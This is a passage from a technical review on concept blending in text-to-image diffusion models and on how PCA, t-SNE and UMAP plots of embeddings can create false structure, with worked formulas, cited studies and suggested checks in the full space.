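A larger study, *Investigating Conceptual Blending of a Diffusion Model for Improving Nonword-to-Image Generation* (Matsuhira, Kastner and colleagues, 2024), used 1,000 random pairs of nouns and ten pictures per pair. It counted a concept as present if CLIP's similarity between the picture and the noun was above a threshold. At the midpoint, 62% of pairs had at least two pictures containing both concepts. Another 24% had at least two pictures of each concept but fewer than two showing both, so what a picture showed depended on the noise.

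The 62% figure overstates how often midpoints give hybrids, because it includes pictures that show the two things side by side, such as a calf in a cave, as well as fused ones, such as an armoured spider. Matsuhira and colleagues don't count these separately. They suggest that side-by-side pictures are more likely when the two things often appear in the same photographs, and fused ones when one noun can serve as an adjective. The criterion is also lenient, since a pair needs only two pictures out of ten to meet it. When one concept had a weight of only 10%, 14% to 26% of pairs still met it, perhaps partly because the detector made mistakes or the nouns were related.

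#### Hybrids without a midpoint

Olearo and colleagues compared the midpoint with three other ways of blending prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.4. One uses the first prompt for the early denoising steps and the second for the rest. Another alternates between the prompts at each step. The third gives one prompt to the first half of the generator's network and the other to the second half. The researchers asked 100 people to rank the results for 22 pairs of prompts. The table shows how often people ranked each alternative above the midpoint.

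| Alternative to the midpoint | All pairs | Same class (lion, cat) | Different classes (turtle, broccoli) | Portrait and painting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch prompts partway | 61% | 51% | 59% | 66% |
| Alternate prompts | 60% | 43% | 62% | 82% |
| Split the network | 55% | 30% | 54% | 76% |

The midpoint did worst overall but was competitive for pairs of the same class. This fits the AID trials, in which people chose plain interpolation most often for similar objects. Olearo and colleagues picked the most appealing of ten pictures for each method, so the results compare the methods at their best. *FreeBlend* (2025), which concentrates on very dissimilar concepts, reports a smaller vote in which a baseline named "Textual", probably the same midpoint method, received only 6 of 300 votes.

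In all three alternatives, the generator receives only the two original embeddings, at different times or in different places, and no intermediate vector is computed. It still draws hybrids that people often prefer. Since the generator can combine a lion and a cat without a hybrid concept in the embedding space, a hybrid image generated from the midpoint doesn't show that the space has such a concept there.

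## How two- and three-dimensional pictures of the space mislead

Papers often plot embeddings as points in two or three dimensions, sometimes with lines joining related concepts. An embedding has hundreds of coordinates, so the plot has to leave out most of the information. The four common methods differ in what they keep.

- **PCA** (principal component analysis) finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance perpendicular to the first, and so on. The plot shows the points' coordinates along the first two or three of these directions, called components.
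- **MDS** (multidimensional scaling) arranges the points so that distances in the plot match the original distances as closely as possible. Its simplest version gives the same picture as PCA when the distances are ordinary straight-line distances.
- **t-SNE** and **UMAP** mainly try to keep each point close to its nearest neighbours, and pay much less attention to larger distances.

A PCA plot is an orthogonal projection, so it preserves some relations exactly. A parallelogram in the full space remains a parallelogram in the plot (or collapses to a line), and the midpoint of two points remains their midpoint. Distances can shrink but not grow. If four points clearly don't form a parallelogram in the plot, they don't form one in the full space either, so a plot can refute a claim about additive structure. It can't confirm one, because it doesn't show how the points differ along the directions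 it leaves out.

Two-dimensional plots vary widely in how much they leave out. The review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) plots 485,900 Wikipedia paragraphs that a language model had turned into vectors of 768 numbers. The first two principal components captured 6.6% of the variance. For mouse brain cells, after standard preprocessing, they captured 49%.

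### Neat shapes from a few points

A PCA plot of only a few points can show a large share of the variance even if the points have no structure. Any n equidistant points vary equally in n − 1 perpendicular directions, so three components show 3/(n − 1) of the variance, which is 60% for six points and 43% for eight. Random vectors in hundreds of dimensions are nearly equidistant, so three components show only a slightly larger share of their variance.

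Trager and colleagues plot 2 × 3 grids of six captions as prisms and 2 × 2 × 2 grids of eight captions as boxes. If either grid were exactly additive, three components would hold all of its variance. The share they would hold for equidistant points equals the share that an additive fit explains by chance. A prism in a plot is therefore little evidence of additive structure until we know how much of the variance the plot shows.

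The shapes in a picture can also mislead. Four equidistant points form a regular tetrahedron, which looks like a square from the right angle. Opposite sides of the square are parallel in the picture, but the corresponding edges of the tetrahedron are perpendicular. In the same way, six equidistant points can look like a prism, and eight can look like a cube.

If the points are exactly equidistant, PCA has no reason to prefer these views, because every direction has the same variance. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, note that PCA then amounts to a random projection and can show "mirages of structure". But even slight additive structure can be enough to make PCA choose the neat view. Write four embeddings as

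$$z_{red,cube} = \bar z + \alpha + \beta + \iota, \qquad z_{red,sphere} = \bar z + \alpha - \beta - \iota,$$
$$z_{blue,cube} = \bar z - \alpha + \beta - \iota, \qquad z_{blue,sphere} = \bar z - \alpha - \beta + \iota,$$

where α is the effect of colour, β the effect of shape and ι the interaction. Suppose that the three are perpendicular and that ι is the shortest. The first two components then show only α and β, so the plot is a perfect rectangle however large the interaction is. In the full space, the cosine between the two steps from blue to red is

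$$\frac{\|\alpha\|^2 - \|\iota\|^2}{\|\alpha\|^2 + \|\iota\|^2}.$$

If α and β are equally long, the plot is the same perfect square in every row of this table.

| Variance shown by two components | Cosine between "parallel" edges | Angle between them |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.08 | 86° |
| 80% | 0.33 | 71° |
| 90% | 0.64 | 50° |
| 95% | 0.81 | 36° |
| 99% | 0.96 | 16° |

This may be one reason plots of word analogies look so convincing. Fournier and colleagues found that the offsets in word2vec's best relations have an average cosine of about 0.3. In this example, four words whose offsets have that cosine would form a perfect square in a plot that shows 79% of their variance.

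### Arcs and waves from gradual change

Sequences of embeddings, such as faces ordered by age or pictures generated along a path, can form a smooth arc in a PCA plot. A random walk also gives an arc, so the arc alone doesn't show that the concept is curved.

*PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) studies walks in which each point is the previous point plus a new random vector. In high dimensions, the steps are nearly perpendicular, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance between two points on the walk is proportional to the number of steps between them. All such walks therefore have almost the same shape, and PCA gives almost the same picture of each.

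They prove that after t of n steps, the position along the k-th component is proportional to

$$\cos\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right), \qquad \text{and the component's share of the variance is}\quad \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}.$$

The first component therefore accounts for 61% of the variance and the second for 15%. Plotting one against the other gives a parabola, because $\cos 2x = 2\cos^2 x - 1$. Simulated walks of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the predicted curves closely. The result requires many more dimensions than steps, and a path of 50 points in CLIP's space would meet that condition.

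Here every step is random and the points have no destination, yet two components hold 76% of the variance and the path traces a clean curve, a pattern that would normally look like strong evidence of simple structure. The generated paths of Skierś and colleagues, with 34% of their variance along the main direction, are less orderly than a random walk. In a long walk that also drifts steadily in one direction, the first component follows the drift and the others still form waves.

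This effect doesn't require randomness. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, discuss Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*, which shows that PCA produces wave-shaped components from data that change smoothly over time or space, even if nothing in the data oscillates. Shifted copies of the same signal produce similar components. When the similarity between two items depends mainly on how far apart they are in the sequence, waves are the most efficient summary of the data.

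Suppose the embeddings of faces change gradually with age. The first component runs from young to old, which is informative. The second has similar values for children and old people and the opposite sign for people in between. Gradual change alone would produce this second pattern, though someone might interpret it as a concept such as dependence on others.

### How t-SNE draws a map

t-SNE works with similarities rather than coordinates. Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, first give every pair of embeddings a similarity that falls off with distance like a bell curve:

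$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\|x_i - x_j\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \ne i}\exp(-\|x_i - x_k\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}, \qquad p_{ij} = \frac{p_{j|i} + p_{i|j}}{2n}.$$

The width $\sigma_i$ is different for every point. The user chooses a number called the perplexity, roughly how many neighbours each point should have, and the algorithm adjusts each width to match it. Typical values are 5 to 50. Points in the plot, $y_i$, have similarities of their own, which fall off more slowly:

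$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1 + \|y_i - y_j\|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \ne l}(1 + \|y_k - y_l\|^2)^{-1}}.$$

The algorithm starts from a random arrangement and moves the points to reduce the mismatch between the two sets of similarities,

$$C = \sum_{i \ne j} p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}.$$

This sum penalises separating neighbours much more than placing unrelated points together. If a pair has a p of 0.1 and a q of 0.01, so that neighbours end up far apart, it adds 0.1 × log 10, or 0.23. If p is 0.01 and q is 0.1, so that unrelated points end up close together, the pair's term is −0.02. This second error is penalised only indirectly, because all the q values sum to 1 and a higher q for unrelated points leaves less for the real neighbours.

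#### The crowding problem

The slower fall-off in the plot is meant to address what van der Maaten and Hinton call the crowding problem. Eleven points can all be equally far from one another in ten dimensions, but only three can in a plane. A plane also has too little room for all the points at moderate distances. Volume in ten dimensions grows with the tenth power of the radius, so if points fill a ten-dimensional ball evenly, only one in 1,024 is within half the radius of the centre, compared with one in four in a disc.

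A plot that places the nearest neighbours correctly has to push moderately distant points much too far out. SNE, the earlier version of t-SNE, used bell curves for similarities in both the data and the plot, and many weak attractions pulled these points back and crowded everything into the middle. For the plot, t-SNE uses a curve that falls off more slowly, so a moderate distance in the data can become a large one in the plot.

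For example, if we use the bell curve $e^{-d^2}$ and ignore the denominators, a distance of 0.5 in the data has a similarity of 0.78, which corresponds to a distance of 0.53 in the plot. A distance of 2 has a similarity of 0.018, which corresponds to 7.3. The second distance is four times the first in the data but 14 times the first in the plot. The method therefore creates some of the white space between clusters.

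No method can avoid the problem entirely. When 1,000 points that are equidistant in the original space are drawn in a plane, the largest distance between them must be at least 30 times the smallest, because points kept a minimum distance apart have to spread out. Chari and Pachter found that two-dimensional plots of biological cells increased the ratio of largest to smallest distance within groups of cells by a factor of 4 to 200. MDS has the same problem. When de Bodt and colleagues applied it to 3,450 human genomes, whose distances from each other are all fairly similar, they got a disc in which the populations were barely separate.

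According to de Bodt and colleagues, the main practical difference between UMAP and t-SNE is that UMAP pulls neighbours together more strongly, which makes clusters more compact.

### Lines, distances and sizes

t-SNE and UMAP treat different regions of the data differently, so shapes in their plots don't mean the same thing as shapes in a PCA plot. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) demonstrates this with artificial data whose structure is known.

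t-SNE can bend straight lines. In one plot, two parallel rows, each of 75 points, curved outwards even though the original data were already two-dimensional. Such a plot is therefore no evidence of whether points form a parallelogram or a straight path in the embedding space. A point halfway between two clusters may also appear somewhere other than between them. For example, De Bodt and colleagues mention that in a plot of genomes, a child whose parents come from different continents may appear inside one population's cluster.

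The distance between clusters in a t-SNE plot may mean nothing. Wattenberg and colleagues made three clusters, with one pair five times as far apart as another. At low perplexities, they looked equidistant. With 50 points per cluster, a perplexity of 50 showed the true layout, but with 200 points per cluster, no perplexity they tried showed it. Similarly, the white space between images and texts in a UMAP plot of the modality gap doesn't measure how wide the gap is.

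The positions of clusters can be equally arbitrary. In *Cluster and then Embed* (Coda, Arias-Castro and Mishne, 2025), ten clusters were all the same distance from one another in ten dimensions, but t-SNE placed some in the middle and the others in a ring around them. If each cluster represented an animal, someone might conclude that the animals in the middle were the most typical.

The size of a cluster in a t-SNE plot is also unreliable, because t-SNE uses wider bell curves around points in sparse regions and narrower ones in dense regions. In one example, one cluster was ten times as spread out as the other, but the two looked about the same size in the plot. Such a plot can't show whether CLIP's embeddings of dogs are more varied than its embeddings of cars.

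Finally, t-SNE can make noise look structured. In one case, 500 random points from a single 100-dimensional cloud appeared to form distinct clumps at a perplexity of 2 but not at a perplexity of 30.

### Why clusters look stronger than they are

Earlier theorems guarantee that t-SNE will show clusters that are far enough apart in the data. Reading a plot requires the converse, that clusters in the plot are well separated in the data. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, prove that this inference fails. For any set of points with clusters, there is another set whose clusters are as weakly separated as one likes, but from which t-SNE can produce exactly the same plots.

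The proof uses a simple property of the similarities. If we add the same constant C to every squared distance, then

$$\frac{e^{-(d_{ij}^2 + C)/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_k e^{-(d_{ik}^2 + C)/2\sigma_i^2}} = \frac{e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_k e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}},$$

because the factor $e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}$ cancels. The rest of the algorithm uses only these similarities, so the plot stays the same.

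Suppose points in the same cluster are 1 apart and points in different clusters are 2 apart, so the squared distances are 1 and 4. Adding 1,000 to each squared distance gives 1,001 and 1,004, or distances of 31.64 and 31.69. The silhouette score, which compares a point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster, falls from 0.5 to 0.0015. The points are now almost equidistant in the full space, but t-SNE still shows two clear clusters.

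Adding a constant is the same as giving every point an extra component in a direction that no other point shares. Details peculiar to each photograph could have roughly this effect on image embeddings. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring such a constant may help by filtering out high-dimensional noise. Adding the constant also doesn't change the order of each point's neighbours, so this result concerns how strong the clusters are, not whether they are artefacts of t-SNE.

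A second, more worrying theorem shows that any plot t-SNE can produce can come from points that are almost equidistant. In one demonstration, 200 such points gave very different plots after their squared distances were changed by no more than 1%. Bergam and colleagues designed these changes to have this effect, so ordinary noise need not alter the plots as much. But high-dimensional data are often close to equidistant, and t-SNE plots are least stable for such data.

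#### Unusual points

Bergam and colleagues also prove that t-SNE can't show how far an extreme outlier is from everything else. In a large t-SNE plot, the gap between an outlier and the other points can't exceed about 3.3 times the diameter of those other points, however extreme the outlier is in the data. In practice, the gap was rarely more than 0.2 times that diameter. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, t-SNE mixed the 50 fraudulent ones with the rest, while PCA kept most of them apart.

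A t-SNE plot can make an outlier produced by vector arithmetic look ordinary. If someone adds "dog" minus "cat" to an image embedding and the result lands far from all real images, the plot may still show it among them.

Points near the centre cause the opposite problem. Bergam and colleagues plotted 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions. When they added one point at the overall mean, the two clusters disappeared from the plot. The added point was the nearest neighbour of most other points, so it accounted for much of their similarity to the rest of the data. UMAP was less sensitive to one such point, though several could still change the shapes of its clusters.

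Studies of embedding arithmetic often plot averages and midpoints alongside real embeddings. The figures from Levi and Gilboa suggest that these computed points could distort the plot. If photographs lie at a distance R from the mean in roughly perpendicular directions, two random photographs are about 1.41R apart, but the midpoint of two photographs is only about 1.22R from a third. The distortion would be weaker if most photographs have close neighbours. Drawing the plot both with and without the computed points would be safer.

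### Plots that change and plots that don't

t-SNE and UMAP usually involve random choices, so the same data can give different plots. Wattenberg and colleagues ran t-SNE five times on points along a knotted loop. At a perplexity of 2, two runs gave a circle and three broke the loop apart in different places. At a perplexity of 50, all five gave the same picture.

Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, studied this on a much larger scale, making more than a million plots of 31 datasets with UMAP's default settings. They compared pairs of plots of the same data by aligning them as closely as possible and measuring how far the points had moved. Some datasets gave almost identical plots every time, while the plots of others varied a great deal. For a dataset of points arranged in circles in three dimensions, even the number of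 visible clusters changed from run to run.

A pattern that appears in every run can still be misleading. When Nylund and colleagues drew points from a single three-dimensional bell curve, UMAP consistently showed denser and sparser regions that weren't part of the distribution. The median of 1,000 aligned plots looked almost the same as a single plot. A random sample always has accidental clumps, and every run uses the same sample, so repeating the run shows only how much the algorithm's own randomness affects the plot.

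One suggested way to reduce false patterns is to change the data slightly before each run, by adding noise or leaving out some of the points, and then take each point's median position across the runs. Adding 1% or 5% noise reduced the false patterns with little effect on standard quality measures. Larger changes tended to improve the overall layout but made local neighbourhoods less accurate. For CLIP, one could go further and embed a fresh sample of images or differently worded captions to check whether a grouping reappears, as a real one should.

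### The dispute over exploratory plots

Biologists have argued most about these methods, because they routinely use t-SNE and UMAP to plot the gene activity of individual cells. Chari and Pachter call such plots "counter-productive" for exploring data. They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the plot with its 30 nearest in the original data. By their measure of mismatch, fewer than 14 were the same on average. Groups of cells that were all close together and groups that were all far apart also looked alike in UMAP plots.

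"The Specious Art of Single-Cell Genomics" introduces a method that forces any dataset into the shape of an elephant. On two measures of accuracy, the elephant did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP, or better. This became the paper's best-known argument that such plots are arbitrary.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the result but rejected the conclusion. The two measures test how well a plot preserves distances between the centres of cell types and distances within each type, and t-SNE and UMAP aren't designed to preserve either. Both methods did much better than the elephant on measures of local structure. More than 90% of cells could be classified correctly from their neighbours in the t-SNE and UMAP plots, compared with less than 62% for the elephant and for PCA.

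The two groups' measurements are compatible. Lause and colleagues also found that the plots preserved fewer than 40% of each cell's ten nearest neighbours. Most of a cell's neighbours in the plot were not its true nearest neighbours, but they were of the same type. The cell types came from clustering the same data, which could have favoured methods that show clusters. Lause and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on simulated cells with known types and reached the same conclusion.

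Lause and colleagues found that cell types were much better separated in the plots than in the original data. They suggest that the original distances contain so much noise that preserving them may be undesirable. Based on the theorem of Bergam and colleagues, the same difference could be called exaggeration. Both interpretations can be true, since a plot may help people notice weak clusters and also make them think the clusters are strong.

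Lause and colleagues have the better argument about exploration, because a plot that keeps cells of the same type together can suggest useful hypotheses. But both sides agree that the plots distort distances, and Lause and colleagues want people to use other methods to verify anything they notice in a plot. So the plots can't be used as evidence for additive structure or intermediate concepts, which are claims about directions and distances.

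De Bodt and colleagues reach a similar position. They aren't neutral, since Kobak and one of UMAP's creators are among them, but their 20 recommendations are cautious. They advise people to compare several methods and settings, to avoid calculations on two-dimensional coordinates, and to test every hypothesis independently. A two- or three-dimensional plot, they write, should not support definitive scientific statements. They also recommend equal scales on both axes. (Stretching one axis keeps parallel lines parallel but changes angles and lengths.)

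De Bodt and colleagues report that people tend to prefer eye-catching plots, and that clear separation between groups makes a plot catch the eye. Researchers who try several settings and publish the most attractive plot will therefore tend to choose one that exaggerates clusters. De Bodt and colleagues therefore ask researchers to say which methods and settings they tried.

Dravilas, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *InfoCIR*, built a tool for image searches that combine a picture with a written description of how to change it. When they plotted CLIP embeddings with UMAP, images grouped by artistic style rather than by subject. This hints at which similarities are strongest in CLIP, but it doesn't mean that the embeddings lack information about subject, which a linear classifier might still read easily.

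They then used labels to correct the plot for this bias. That makes sense in a search tool, but a plot adjusted this way is no longer evidence of how CLIP arranges images. With 768 dimensions and a few hundred images, even a linear projection can almost always separate two groups with randomly assigned labels.

### Checks in the full space

The simplest check for a PCA plot is to print each axis's share of variance and compare the total with that of the same number of equidistant points. For a plot of eight captions, 50% in three components is barely above the 43% expected without structure, while 95% would be hard to explain by chance. The comparison is less useful for sequences, because a random walk has 76% of its variance in two components no matter how many points it has.

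If two edges look parallel in the plot, one can check by computing the cosine between the corresponding difference vectors in the full space and comparing their lengths. In a true parallelogram, the cosine is 1 and the lengths are equal. As with word analogies, repeating the comparison with mismatched pairs shows how much of the similarity comes only from the positions of the two groups.

For t-SNE and UMAP, neighbour overlap is more informative. This is the share of a point's ten nearest neighbours in the plot that are also among its ten nearest in the full space by cosine similarity, averaged over all points. With 1,000 points, a random arrangement would score about 1%. A score of 30% would show that the plot contains real information, but also that seven in ten neighbours in the plot are wrong. The average can hide regions where overlap is low, so it helps to compute the overlap separately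 for the points that a claim depends on.

A plot of the embeddings can be checked against a plot of random data that lack only the proposed structure. When a sequence of points forms an arc, shuffling their order is too weak a test because it destroys all gradual change. A random walk with steps of similar size is a better comparison. For clusters, one can draw random vectors from a single Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the embeddings, then plot them with the same settings. If they form similar clusters, the clusters in the original plot aren't evidence of separate concepts.

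For a grid of captions, one can reassign the captions to the cells at random and measure the additive fit again in the full space. Not counting rearrangements that leave the fit unchanged, eight captions in a 2 × 2 × 2 grid have 840 arrangements, and six in a 2 × 3 grid have 60. If the embeddings were random, the correct arrangement would fit best with probability one in 840 or one in 60. Four captions in a 2 × 2 grid have only three arrangements, so the correct one would fit best a third of the time by chance.
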